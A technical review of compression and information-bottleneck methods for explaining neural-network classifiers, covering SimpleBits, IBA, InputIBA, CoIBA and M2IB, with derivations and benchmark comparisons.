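Schirrmeister and colleagues measure code length with a Glow network trained on 80 Million Tiny Images, a broad collection of small photographs. Glow converts an image x into an equally long list of numbers z, its latent code, and can convert z back into x exactly. Training makes the latent codes resemble Gaussian noise. The probability of an image then follows from the formula

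log p(x) = log p₀(z) + log |det J(x)|

where p₀ is the Gaussian density and J holds the derivatives of z with respect to x. The second term measures how much the conversion stretches the space around x.

In the first use of SimpleBits, a second network, the simplifier, redraws every training image. It is a U-Net, an encoder and decoder with extra connections that carry fine detail directly from one to the other. The architecture therefore forces nothing out, and all the pressure to discard comes from the loss. For a batch of images X with labels y, training proceeds as follows:

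1. The simplifier turns X into X̃.
2. The classifier f takes one training step on X̃ and y, which gives an updated classifier f′.
3. The simplifier's parameters change so as to lower the loss below, with gradients that pass back through the classifier's training step.

loss = −λ log p(X̃) + 10 ℓ( f′(X), y ) + ℓ( f(X̃), y ) + ℓ( f′(X̃), y )

Here ℓ is the ordinary classification loss and λ is the trade-off weight. The first term is the code length. The second measures how well the classifier labels the original images after a training step on the simplified ones. It has a weight of 10 because it matters most and because gradients through the training step are much smaller than the other gradients. The last two terms stabilise training by keeping the labels of the simplified images close to the correct ones.

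If the loss scored only the simplified images, the simplifier could turn every frog into one picture and every ship into another. The classifier would quickly learn to tell ten pictures apart, and ten simple pictures take very few bits. Each picture would then be a copy of the label in image form, and Kolchinsky and colleagues found that copying the label is optimal for the information bottleneck. Scoring the updated classifier on the originals discourages this, because a training step on one standard frog does little to help the classifier recognise frogs in other poses and colours. It is only a partial safeguard, since the last two terms still reward any picture that the classifier already labels correctly, including a standard one.

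A simplifier could save bits by lowering the contrast of an image, and a classifier with normalisation layers would restore it. Schirrmeister and colleagues therefore used a classifier without such layers, a small Wide ResNet that reaches 91.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They also switched off the bit penalty for any image on which the updated classifier's loss exceeded 0.1, meaning that it gave the correct label a probability below about 90%. The penalty therefore applies less often to images that are hard to classify, so the detail left in a simplified image may reflect this rule as well as the detail's relevance.

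### Planted distractors

To check whether the simplifier removes what is irrelevant, Schirrmeister and colleagues made four collections in which they knew the answer.

| Image | Label | What remains after simplification |
|---|---|---|
| A digit beside an item of clothing, in random order | The digit | The digit, with the clothing almost gone |
| A digit with random noise added | The digit | The digit without visible noise |
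| A digit blended with a CIFAR-10 photograph | The digit | The digit and slight traces of colour |
| A CIFAR-10 photograph with stripes over it | Whether the stripes are horizontal or vertical | Only the tips of vertical stripes |

They judged the removal by eye from example images. The noise test is the easiest of the four because noise takes the most bits, so almost any method that saves bits would remove it. The side-by-side test is more informative. In the averages above, noise takes about 15 times as many bits as digits, but clothing takes only about one and a half times as many, so code length alone gives much less reason to erase the clothing and keep the digit.

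In the stripes test, a few pixels at the end of a vertical stripe are enough to identify one class, and their absence identifies the other. The simplifier therefore does not need to draw anything for a horizontally striped photograph. Someone who saw only the resulting blank image would find no evidence for its label, although the classifier assigns the label correctly. To understand the decision, they would have to compare the blank image with the simplified images that show stripe ends.

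The tips also show how little a classifier needs when it is trained on simplified images. A classifier trained on the full photographs might use the whole length of the stripes.

### Accuracy against bits

In ordinary datasets, nobody knows in advance which parts of the images are irrelevant. Schirrmeister and colleagues repeated the training on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 with different values of λ and plotted accuracy against bits per dimension. At λ = 0 the procedure is equivalent to conventional training, and a large enough λ turns every image black. They measured accuracy after the joint training, after fine-tuning on the simplified images, and after training a classifier from scratch on only the simplified images.

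Accuracy falls as the images lose bits, and it falls more on complex datasets such as CIFAR-10 than on simple ones. One proposed explanation is that CIFAR-10 images contain little redundancy. Another is that irrelevant variation helps a classifier generalise, much as random shifts and added noise do during training. If the second explanation is right, some of the lost bits helped the classifier learn but aren't needed to classify any particular image, so the drop in accuracy overstates how much of an image a trained classifier needs.

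SimpleBits gave higher accuracy for the same number of bits than three simpler methods: Gaussian blur, JPEG compression, and a simplifier that minimises code length plus the squared pixel difference from the original. The third comparison is the most useful because that simplifier uses the same measure of code length but no labels, so the advantage of SimpleBits over it must come from the classification terms.

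At low bit rates, the CIFAR-10 images keep colour only in some cases, such as the green of a frog or the blue sky behind a plane. Selected examples also suggest that the classifier uses shortcuts. Images it labels as cars tend to keep a red texture, those it labels as horses a red-brown texture, and those it labels as ships a dark lower half under a bright upper half. These features appear in both correctly and incorrectly labelled images. Schirrmeister and colleagues offer them as starting points for checking whether ordinary classifiers rely on the same features.

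### Condensed datasets and chest radiographs

Schirrmeister and colleagues also use SimpleBits for dataset condensation, which replaces a large training set with a few synthetic images, sometimes one per class. They start with a method that adjusts the synthetic images until they produce nearly the same gradients in a classifier as real images do. They then add the code length of the synthetic images to the method's loss. On the four collections above, the synthetic images became smoother and took far fewer bits, while classifiers trained on them kept most of their accuracy. When a classifier learned three collections of digits one after another, condensed images with about a ninth of the bits preserved what it had learned earlier as well as the originals did.

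They also condensed a set of chest radiographs. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), the simplified image of the diseased class has a larger white region at the bottom of the lung. For sex, the simplified female image has slightly smaller lungs. Both differences agree with known radiology, but they are hard to see without a coloured overlay. Because radiologists already knew what to look for, the test gives little evidence about whether the method would help someone find an unknown feature.

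### Simplifying an image for a finished classifier

The third use comes closest to explaining a decision. After training, the classifier's parameters stay fixed, and the method solves a new optimisation problem for each image. Schirrmeister and colleagues imagine that the classifier has partly forgotten what it learned, and look for a simple image that would help it relearn what it needs for this prediction.

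1. Multiply the classifier's parameters by scaling factors between 0.8 and 0.95. The weakened classifier f_s mostly gives similar predictions to the original f, but with the probability spread more evenly over the labels.
2. Compute KL( f(x) ‖ f_s(x) ), the divergence between the two predictions on the original image x, and its gradient with respect to the scaling factors. A negative entry means that restoring the parameter would bring the weakened prediction closer to the original one.
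3. Compute the gradient of KL( f(x) ‖ f_s(x̃) ) for a candidate image x̃. Compare its direction with that of the first gradient in each layer, using only the entries that were negative for the original image.
4. Add penalties for differences in prediction, and add the code length of the candidate. Adjust the candidate to lower the total, and repeat from the first step.

With g(x) and g(x̃) for the two gradients and D for the distance between their directions, the full loss is

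loss = D( g(x), g(x̃) ) + KL( f(x) ‖ f(x̃) ) + KL( f_s(x) ‖ f_s(x̃) ) − λ log p(x̃)

Any simple image that gets the same probabilities as the original would satisfy the two KL terms. The gradient term also requires the candidate's gradient to restore the same parameters as the original's, which ties the candidate more closely to the way the classifier processed the original image. No term refers to the correct label, so if the classifier mistakes a cat for a frog, the simplified image should preserve the evidence for "frog". The fine-tuned decoders of Palacio and colleagues, by contrast, could lower their loss by correcting the mistake.

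The search adjusts the candidate's latent code, from which Glow generates the pixels. Schirrmeister and colleagues found that the search worked better when they scored blends of the original and the candidate. At each step, they draw a random point between the two latent codes and compute the gradient and prediction terms on the image at that point. This keeps the search from losing information that it can't recover. But most scored images still contain part of the original, so a low loss is weaker evidence that the fully simplified image is sufficient. Anyone relying on that image should pass it through the classifier separately.

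Their main evidence is six misclassified CIFAR-10 images. For each one, they inspected the simplified version, guessed what had misled the classifier, and edited the original photograph accordingly. They removed black dots from one image, the top of a tree from another, a circle from a third, fine texture from a fourth, and colour from the remaining two. The classifier then labelled all six correctly.

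These edits are better evidence than the simplified images alone because they change the real photograph and test a prediction about the result. But a classifier with 91.2% accuracy makes about 880 errors on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, and Schirrmeister and colleagues chose these six by hand. They do not report how often such edits fail, or how often an unrelated edit of similar size would also correct an error. The second rate matters because a misclassified image may lie close to the boundary between two labels, where many changes would switch the label. Removing all the colour from a photograph is also a large change that can affect much more than the suspected feature. Schirrmeister and colleagues describe the method as a source of hypotheses to test on real data, and six successes are enough to support that use.

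### Does it matter which generative model counts the bits?

SimpleBits favors images to which the generative model assigns high probability, so a different model could leave different features in the image. Schirrmeister and colleagues compared Glow with a PixelCNN and a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, and found that code length increased with visual complexity in all three.

Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) made the comparison on a larger scale in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*. They ranked CIFAR-10's test images by the probability each of several models gives them, then computed the rank correlation between models, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.89 between a diffusion model and PixelCNN++, and 0.75 between PixelCNN++ and iGPT, which generates images pixel by pixel as a language model generates text. The ranking also depended little on the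 training data. When the researchers retrained Glow on a single image, the one the fully trained models had rated least probable, it still ranked simple images highest, and its ranking had a correlation of at least 0.84 with the one from full training.

The exception was DINOv2, which learns to represent images rather than generate them. Lu and colleagues derived a probability from its internal geometry, and the resulting ranking had almost no correlation with those of the diffusion model, PixelCNN++ and iGPT. They attribute this to CIFAR-10's low resolution, since DINOv2 was trained on much larger images.

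The choice of generative model therefore probably matters little for SimpleBits, though with a correlation of 0.75, the models' scores can still differ on individual images. A greater concern is the bias that the models share. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched for the images to which diffusion models assign the highest probability. They found blurry pictures and cartoon-like drawings, although the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring a photograph of a face always raised its probability, and stronger blur raised it more.

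Any method that minimises code length tends to produce smooth shapes and flat colours, whatever the classifier needs. If a simplified frog looks like a green cartoon, the cartoon style may come from the generative model, and only the features that remain after simplification are evidence about the classifier. Simplifying the same photograph without the classification terms and comparing the results could help separate the two influences. The simplifier that minimises code length and pixel error provides this comparison for accuracy, and the same could be done for individual explanations.

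The shared preference for fewer bits also affects which evidence remains when more than one kind would produce the same prediction. Suppose a classifier recognises leopards by their spots but would give the same probabilities to a smooth yellow shape. The spots take many bits and the yellow shape takes few, so a search that matched only the prediction would discard the spots. A reader might then conclude that the classifier relies on colour. The gradient term in the third use of SimpleBits should reduce this risk, but nobody has measured by how much.

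*Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) confirms the same bias in rectified flows, newer generative models that move images along nearly straight paths from noise to data. *Devil is in the Details* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2025) shows how to set an image's log-probability while a diffusion model generates it. The method corrects the model's path at each step so that the log-probability changes by a prescribed amount, and a higher target gives a less detailed image. This could directly generate an image of a chosen code length, but the method does not require the image to preserve a classifier's prediction.

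They also found that typical probabilities differ considerably between classes, for example between foxes and whistles. A single value of λ would then simplify inputs from some classes more strongly than others, so the amount of detail left would not be comparable between classes.

*Interpretable Measures of Conceptual Similarity by Complexity-Constrained Descriptive Auto-Encoding* (2024) counts the bits of a text description instead of an image. It searches for the best description of an image within a length limit, scoring each one by the probability a diffusion model assigns to the image given the text. The method is meant for comparing images, but it avoids the preference for blur because it leaves the image unchanged.

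### Keeping what label-preserving changes leave intact

A generative model determines which information takes few bits to keep. In *Lossy Compression for Lossless Prediction*, Dubois, Ullrich and colleagues (2021) instead ask the user to specify which information is safe to discard. Rotating a photograph slightly or changing its brightness, for example, rarely changes the correct label. If no task of interest depends on such changes, a compressor can discard information about them.

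Let M(x) be a function that gives two inputs the same value exactly when a permitted change turns one into the other. Dubois and colleagues prove that the smallest number of bits that serves every task unaffected by those changes is

rate = H( M(X) ) − δ

where H is the entropy and δ is the increase in prediction loss that the user accepts, measured in bits. The formula holds as long as δ is smaller than the entropy. Accepting one more bit of loss saves exactly one bit of storage.

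Three fair coin flips show how this differs from the information bottleneck. If the order of the flips never matters, M is the number of heads. Its entropy is 1.81 bits, compared with 3 bits for the full sequence and 1 bit for the majority vote. The extra 0.81 bits over the vote make it possible to answer other questions about the same flips, such as whether all three agree. Because the code must work for a whole family of tasks, it can't be reduced to the label for one of them.

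Their first compressor alters an image at random, encodes the altered copy and trains a decoder to produce the unaltered original. With x for the original and z for the code of the altered copy, the loss is

loss = −log q(z) − β log q(x|z)

where q(z) is a learned distribution that determines the length of the code, and q(x|z) is the decoder. The encoder has no reason to record how the copy was altered, since the decoder never has to reproduce the alteration. A second compressor has no decoder. It learns to recognise which codes come from altered copies of the same image.

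The number of bits needed depends largely on which changes are permitted. On MNIST, the first compressor needed 185.3, 79.0 and 5.7 bits per image with three different sets of changes, all of which preserve the label. The most drastic change, which replaces an image with another example of the same digit, gave 5.7 bits. This is not far above the 3.3 bits needed to name one of ten digits.

For photographs, Dubois and colleagues used CLIP, a network trained to match 400 million images with their captions. They treated a caption as an altered version of its image, so the code keeps roughly what a detailed caption would contain. They left CLIP's parameters fixed and trained a small compressor on its output. The table shows the results on ImageNet. The accuracy for both codes is that of a small classifier trained on them.

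| What is stored | Bits per image | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG image | 1,490,000 | 76.1 |
| CLIP's output | 15,200 | 76.5 |
| CLIP's output after further compression | 1,350 | 76.3 |

The accuracy in the first row is that of a strong supervised network given uncompressed images. The method in the last row uses about 1,100 times fewer bits than JPEG. CLIP alone reduces the bits by a factor of 98, and the added compressor reduces them by another factor of 11. The saving also depends on the size of the JPEG files, because the code has nearly the same length for every image. It was only sevenfold on the tiny images of CIFAR-10, but between 35-fold and 150-fold on six other datasets.

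This is much stronger compression than SimpleBits aims for, but it explains less about a particular classifier. The permitted changes are those that don't affect the correct label, but a trained classifier may still react to them. If a classifier depends on brightness when it shouldn't, a compressor that discards brightness removes the evidence an auditor would want. The most successful codes also can't be viewed as images. When Dubois and colleagues did decode images from the STL-10 photograph collection, classifiers trained on the decoded images were 25.1 points less accurate than on the originals. Classifiers that received the codes directly lost only 16.1 points, so some of the information in the codes was harder to use after they were decoded into images.

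## How does added noise measure the information a network needs?

A compressor that redraws an image can add details that the original never had. A compressor that only adds noise avoids this, because every value it passes on is an original value made less certain. The loss can also be measured directly in bits, since a noisier value carries less information about the original. *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea in Information Bottleneck Attribution (IBA). Like other attribution methods, IBA scores each part of an input by its importance for a prediction, but its scores are amounts of information.

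### Replacing activations with noise

IBA keeps the classifier frozen and works at one of its internal layers. In a convolutional network, such a layer holds a grid of positions with a list of numbers at each, one per filter. These numbers are the activations, and the filters are also known as channels. The layer chosen for ResNet-50 has 28 by 28 positions and 512 channels, which makes 401,408 activations for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Each activation R becomes

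Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

where ε is Gaussian noise and λ is a mask value between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the activation passes unchanged. At λ = 0 only noise passes, and the later layers receive nothing about the original value.

The noise has the mean μ and variance σ² that this activation has over many images, which keeps the values in a range the later layers can handle. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture Z does not generally have the mean and variance of R. The match is exact only when Z is all signal or all noise, and an equal mixture of signal and independent noise has half the usual variance.

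The method then looks for the noisiest mask that still gives the right label, by minimising

loss = −log f_y(Z) + β L

where f_y(Z) is the probability of the target label y after the noise, β is the trade-off weight, and L measures how much information gets through.

### Why the information term is an upper bound

The ideal choice for L would be the mutual information between the activations and their noisy versions:

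I(R;Z) = average over R of KL( p(Z|R) ‖ p(Z) )

The first distribution, p(Z|R), is simple. Once R is known, Z is Gaussian with mean λR + (1 − λ)μ and standard deviation (1 − λ)σ. The second, p(Z), describes the noisy values over all possible images, and nobody can compute it. Schulz and colleagues put a Gaussian q(Z) with mean μ and variance σ² in its place, as Alemi and colleagues had done for the deep variational bottleneck. For any q,

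log [p(Z|R) / p(Z)] = log [p(Z|R) / q(Z)] − log [p(Z) / q(Z)]

and averaging both sides over R and Z gives

I(R;Z) = average over R of KL( p(Z|R) ‖ q(Z) ) − KL( p(Z) ‖ q(Z) )

The last term subtracts a KL divergence, which is never negative, so dropping it cannot make the result smaller. The remaining expression, L, is therefore an upper bound on the mutual information.

For one activation that lies t standard deviations from its mean, the bound has a closed form:

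cost = −ln(1 − λ) + [(1 − λ)² + λ²t²] / 2 − 1/2

The KL divergence is in nats because it uses the natural logarithm, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. At λ = 0.5 and t = 2, the divergence is 0.693 + 0.625 − 0.5 = 0.818 nats, or 1.18 bits. At λ = 0, it is 0 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for any activation.

| Mask value λ | Activation at its mean (bits) | One standard deviation away (bits) | Two standard deviations away (bits) |
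|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| 0.9 | 2.61 | 3.19 | 4.94 |

The measured information is higher for unusual activations. It is above zero even for an activation exactly at its mean, because when little noise is added, the value passed to later layers still shows that the original was close to average. As λ approaches 1, the measured information grows without limit.

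The same formula shows how loose the bound can be. If the activation is itself Gaussian and λ is 0.5 for every image, signal and noise contribute equal variance to Z, and the exact mutual information is 0.5 bits, while the bound averages 0.64 bits. The extra 0.14 bits is the dropped term, which is nonzero here because q has twice the variance of Z. The bound is also loose because q treats all activations as independent, so two channels that always carry the same value count twice.

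### A mask for each image, or a network that predicts it

Schulz and colleagues find the mask in two ways. The first optimises a separate mask for each input. Every λ starts at 0.993, so almost no information is lost at first, and a few steps of gradient descent then add noise wherever the network can lose information and still predict the label. Blurring the mask slightly prevents a grid pattern, which otherwise appears because pooling and strided filters skip some positions. To draw a heatmap, they add up the measured information over the channels at each position and stretch the 28 by 28 grid to the size of the image. In one example, the heatmap shows up to 3 bits per pixel on the faces of some monkeys and close to zero on the tree beside them.

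The second version is amortised. A readout network, trained on the whole training set, predicts the mask from the activations of several layers in a noise-free pass, so a new image needs no separate optimisation.

The table shows how each version affects ResNet-50, which labels 76.0% of the images correctly without noise. k is the number of activations in the layer, and information is the bound L divided by k.

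| β | Information, fitted mask | Accuracy, fitted mask (%) | Information, readout | Accuracy, readout (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1/k | 0.525 | 96.3 | 0.628 | 75.6 |
| 1/k | 0.248 | 100.0 | 0.222 | 73.5 |
| 10/k | 0.098 | 98.4 | 0.079 | 66.0 |
| 100/k | 0.019 | 42.7 | 0.023 | 30.2 |

ResNet is far more accurate with fitted masks than on the intact images. The loss contains the correct label, so when ResNet misclassifies an image, the optimisation can remove the evidence for the wrong label and keep the rest. The readout network predicts masks without the label, and with those masks accuracy falls as information is lost. The comparison is rough because the readout version adds noise at an earlier layer, but much of the gap probably comes from having the correct label in the loss. Someone explaining a mistake should therefore fit the mask to the label the network gave.

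At β = 10/k, the fitted mask totals tens of thousands of bits over 401,408 activations, far more than the ten needed to specify a label. Part of the excess arises because the bound is loose, and the rest because the compressor cannot encode the label directly. The bit counts are therefore more useful for comparing regions of an image than for estimating the total information the network needs.

### Degradation and bounding-box tests

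Schulz and colleagues check the heatmaps with a degradation test. They cut each image into square tiles and rank the tiles by score. They then replace the tiles one by one with a constant value, recording the probability of the target label at each step. They do this twice, once starting from the highest-scored tile and once from the lowest. They rescale the probabilities so that 1 is the average for intact images and 0 is the average for fully replaced ones. With a good ranking, the probability falls quickly in the first run and stays high for a long time in the second, so the test score is the area between the two curves. The second run bears on sufficiency because only the tiles ranked as important remain near its end.

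Their bounding-box test uses rectangles drawn around the objects in ImageNet photographs. If a rectangle contains n pixels, the test result is the share of the n highest-scored pixels that fall inside it. They ran the test on 11,849 images in which the rectangle covers less than a third of the picture.

The table compares IBA at β = 10/k with other attribution methods. Grad-CAM weights the maps of the last convolutional layer by their gradients, and Guided Grad-CAM combines the result with a finer map that follows edges. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards through the network, and its row shows the variant that did better on the bounding-box test. The degradation scores are for tiles of 14 by 14 pixels.

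| Method | ResNet-50, degradation | ResNet-50, bounding box | VGG-16, degradation | VGG-16, bounding box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.000 | 0.167 | 0.000 | 0.167 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.541 | 0.465 | 0.517 | 0.399 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.577 | 0.468 | 0.576 | 0.419 |
| LRP | – | – | 0.467 | 0.441 |
| IBA, readout | 0.536 | 0.484 | 0.536 | 0.437 |
| IBA, fitted mask | 0.571 | 0.620 | 0.585 | 0.593 |

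On the bounding-box test, the fitted masks score 0.152 higher than the best competing method on both networks. The readout version scores barely higher than Guided Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 and slightly lower than LRP on VGG-16. In the degradation test on ResNet-50, IBA and Guided Grad-CAM score about the same, with IBA 0.006 lower with large tiles and 0.007 higher with 8 by 8 pixel tiles. That comparison may favour IBA slightly, because Schulz and colleagues tuned IBA's settings on the degradation score but used the inventors' recommended settings for the other methods.

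The large lead on bounding boxes is harder to interpret. A heatmap scores well on this test if it highlights the area where people say the object is. But a classifier might recognise a locomotive by its tracks, an example Schulz and colleagues use themselves, and a correct heatmap of that classifier would score badly.

### What zero bits guarantee

Schulz and colleagues guarantee that if L is zero for a region, the network does not need information from that region for its prediction, though it may still use the region when there is no noise. In a photograph of two dogs, for example, one dog may be enough for the label, so the mask can replace the other with noise even though the unmodified network uses both. The choice of what to leave out is arbitrary, as with the majority vote on 111. Schulz and colleagues report that fitted masks may discard evidence when an image contains several instances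 of an object, and that the heatmaps vary slightly from run to run.

The guarantee also requires the network to give the right label with the noise added. At β = 1000/k or more, every region has zero bits, but the probability of the correct label is also zero, so the zero bit values don't show which regions are unnecessary.

A score close to zero gives a weaker guarantee than a score of exactly zero. The method computes each mask value λ with a sigmoid function, which never reaches 0. If λ were 0.01 for every activation, each would contribute about 0.0002 bits and the heatmap would look empty. But over 401,408 activations, the bound on the total would still be 87 bits, several times the ten bits needed to identify a label.

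The guarantee also holds only when information is removed using noise with a matched mean and variance. Sarpong and Commey (2026) likewise conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the results of any attribution method have meaning only relative to assumptions such as the reference values and the perturbations.

The most practical weakness is that the heatmap is drawn over pixels, while the method replaces activations in a layer with noise. Each of the layer's 28 by 28 positions lines up with a square of 8 by 8 pixels, but the activations there depend on a window of the photograph about 90 pixels wide. The pixels under a position with zero bits can therefore also lie in the windows of neighbouring positions with many bits. Painting over those pixels would change the neighbouring activations and might change the label. The guarantee covers noise in the layer, and it applies only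 approximately to pixels once the grid is stretched to the size of the image.

### Moving the bottleneck to the pixels

Moving the noise to an earlier layer should help because the windows there are smaller, but Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) found in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* that it makes another problem worse. The Gaussian q is a reasonable approximation in deep layers, but near the input it greatly overestimates the information, so the optimisation removes too much. In their example, a VGG-16 labels a photograph of a broom, and the broom gradually disappears from the heatmap as the noise moves to the first layer.

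Their method, InputIBA, uses a deep layer to work out what the pixels should cost:

1. Fit an ordinary IBA mask at a deep layer. This gives a distribution of noisy activations, Z*, that still produces the label.
2. Look for a mask on the pixels, λ_G, and a noise level such that the noisy image, after passing through the network up to that layer, produces the same distribution as Z*. A discriminator network learns to tell the two sets of activations apart, and the pixel mask changes until it no longer can.
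3. Fit a final pixel mask Λ with the same kind of loss as IBA, but compare each noisy pixel with the distribution from step 2 in place of the plain Gaussian.

For a pixel t standard deviations from its mean, the cost in step 3 is

cost = ln[(1 − λ_G Λ) / (1 − Λ)] + [(1 − Λ)² + t²Λ²(1 − λ_G)²] / [2(1 − λ_G Λ)²] − 1/2

With λ_G = 0 this is IBA's formula, so a pixel at two standard deviations with Λ = 0.5 counts as 1.18 bits. The same pixel counts as 0.50 bits if λ_G is 0.5, and as zero if λ_G is 1. Pixels that helped to reproduce the deep activations in step 2 therefore count for few bits, and all others can count for as many as under IBA's formula.

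IBA's bound does not carry over here, because it relies on q being the same for every image, and the distribution from step 2 depends on the image under study. At λ_G = 1, a pixel can pass almost unchanged while its measured information is zero, so a measurement of zero no longer means that no information gets through. Zhang and colleagues therefore show the mask Λ itself as the explanation. A mask value of 0 still means that the pixel consists only of noise, and if the network gives the right label under that mask, it doesn't need the pixel.

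They compared the methods on VGG-16 with two tests that resemble degradation. Deletion blackens the highest-scored pixels first, and a smaller area under the probability curve is better. Insertion adds the highest-scored pixels first to a blurred copy of the image, and a larger area is better. They also replaced the bounding-box test, which uses only the ranking of the pixels and so gives a perfect score to a heatmap with 1 inside the rectangle and 0.25 everywhere else. Their replacement, the effective heat ratio, divides the total score inside the rectangle by the number of pixels above a threshold and averages this over many thresholds.

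| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Effective heat ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| InputIBA | 0.710 | 0.045 | 0.476 |
| IBA | 0.713 | 0.090 | 0.356 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.703 | 0.133 | 0.283 |
| Extremal perturbation | 0.676 | 0.135 | 0.421 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.529 | 0.132 | 0.421 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.358 | 0.210 | 0.155 |

InputIBA halves IBA's deletion score, so it is better at finding pixels whose removal harms the prediction. On insertion, which is closer to a test of sufficiency, the two methods are equal within the margin of error. InputIBA's gain in the heat ratio mostly reflects sharper heatmaps. Guided backpropagation, which traces edges, also beats IBA on that measure. Schulz and colleagues had found that its heatmaps stay much the same when they replace the network's parameters with random ones, so a method can evidently do well on localisation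 without explaining the network.

The input-level mask makes a clearer difference for text. Zhang and colleagues trained an LSTM, a network that reads text word by word and keeps a running summary, to classify film reviews. In their example review, IBA gave every word a high score because the hidden values at each word also depend on the words before it. InputIBA picked out words that expressed an opinion.

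Neither IBA nor InputIBA performs best in every test. *Pixel-Level Explanation of Multiple Instance Learning Models in Biomedical Single Cell Images* (Sadafi, Adonkina and colleagues, 2023) applied both to classifiers that identify leukaemia subtypes from images of many blood cells per patient. Two of InputIBA's inventors co-wrote the paper. On one dataset, Grad-CAM did best. On the other, InputIBA and LRP did best at insertion and deletion, while LRP and IBA did best when the researchers removed the important pixels and retrained the classifier. IBA also gave a clearer signal at the third convolutional layer than at the deepest one, so the advice to add the noise as deep as possible does not apply to every architecture.

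### Transformers and the choice of layer

*Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020) applied IBA to language transformers, where it outperformed two widely used attribution methods, integrated gradients and LIME, on four datasets. Transformers divide their input into tokens, which are pieces of words in a text or square patches in an image, and in each layer every token can take in information from the others. After a few layers, the token for one patch may contain information from anywhere in the image, so positions in a layer correspond even less closely to positions in the input than they do in a convolutional network.

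In *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed that IBA's heatmap depends heavily on the layer where noise is added. For one photograph, the heatmap from the second layer highlights a barrel, while those from the fifth and eighth highlight the top and the bottom of some wheels. Heatmaps from layers further apart resemble each other less. No layer is best for most images, so anyone using IBA has to search for a good one.

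CoIBA, the method of Hong and colleagues, adds noise at several layers simultaneously, from the fourth to the twelfth in a standard-sized vision transformer. Each patch has one mask value, which applies to all channels at all of these layers. A patch with a value of 0 is replaced by noise at every one of these layers, so information about it cannot return to that position from another token. Hong and colleagues can therefore claim that what the mask discards is unnecessary at every layer where they add noise. But the patches have already exchanged some information by the fourth layer, so the claim is still more about tokens than pixels.

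On 6,000 ImageNet photographs and a standard vision transformer, CoIBA lowered IBA's deletion score from 17.2 to 13.0 and raised its insertion score from 59.1 to 62.6, on a scale of 0 to 100. The gain was larger on a bigger transformer, where insertion rose from 54.9 to 61.1. Averaging IBA maps from all layers also helped, but only on images the network labelled with high confidence, whereas CoIBA also helped on uncertain ones.

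Results are more mixed on FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-drawn birds with known body parts. CoIBA's overall score was 89.8, against 80.8 for IBA. Nearly all of the difference came from a test of whether the heatmap changes properly with the class in question, where CoIBA scored 98.2 and IBA 71.7. IBA, the older method, was slightly better at finding a sufficient part of the input. It scored 97.8 against CoIBA's 94.2 in the preservation check, which keeps only the parts that a method marks as important and checks whether the prediction stays the same.

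These methods all add noise to a network that is already trained. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) instead describes training a vision transformer with bottlenecks on the messages between its patches.

### Captions in place of labels

CLIP, the network that matches images with captions, has no fixed list of labels for the classification loss to refer to. It turns an image and a text into two lists of numbers, their embeddings, and measures how similar these are. Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023), in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution*, let each side serve as the target for the other. For an image, their method M2IB maximises

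I(Z_image; E_text) − β I(Z_image; X_image)

where Z_image is the noisy version of an internal layer, E_text the embedding of the caption, and X_image the image. A second mask on the text has the embedding of the image as its target. The second term has the same kind of upper bound as in IBA. For the first, Wang and colleagues assume that the caption's embedding e is Gaussian around the embedding g that the noisy image produces. Its log-probability is then −‖e − g‖²/2 plus a constant. Both embeddings have length 1, so this equals their cosine similarity minus 1, plus the constant. Maximising the first term therefore comes down to keeping the noisy image similar to its caption.

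To test the heatmaps, Wang and colleagues multiplied each image by its map and counted how often the similarity to the caption rose. It rose for 41.6% of web photographs, against 37.4% with the best competing method, and for 45.9% of chest radiographs, against 35.1%. The maps had a 22.6% overlap with marked regions in the radiographs, only one percentage point more than a plain gradient map. On captions, a competing method that tries many combinations of words did better, 46.9% to 38.6%.

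M2IB sometimes marks only part of an object, such as a section of a bridge. Wang and colleagues suspect that CLIP relies on only a few patterns in these cases. But the compression term would produce the same result even if CLIP used the whole bridge, as long as part of it were enough. Wang and colleagues also warn that the heatmap depends on the settings for β, the layer and the noise.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, objected to this dependence on β and to the randomness of the noise. They also pointed out that a KL divergence is never negative, so the heatmaps cannot show evidence against a match. M2IB highlighted a cat's face when the text was about a dog. Their replacement multiplies the whole layer by a single number λ, lets the noise shrink to nothing, and follows the similarity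 S as λ goes from 0 to 1. An activation z_i receives the score

z_i × (average over λ of the derivative of S with respect to that activation, taken at λz)

The scores can be negative, and they add up to the difference in similarity between the full layer and one set to zero. The formula is that of integrated gradients, applied to a hidden layer with zero as the baseline. It removes both the randomness and β, but it no longer measures information. Without noise, dividing by λ recovers the original activations exactly, so the layer carries as much information at λ = 0.1 as at λ = 1.

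Zhu and colleagues report that their noise-free method improves on M2IB modestly for images and greatly for text. On ImageNet, keeping only the important part raised the similarity for 53.1% of images, compared with 49.4% for M2IB, and for 56.1% of texts, compared with 25.4%. The advantage on text may depend on the set-up. In later tests on web captions and descriptions of objects in photographs, M2IB lost less similarity than the noise-free method when only the important words remained.

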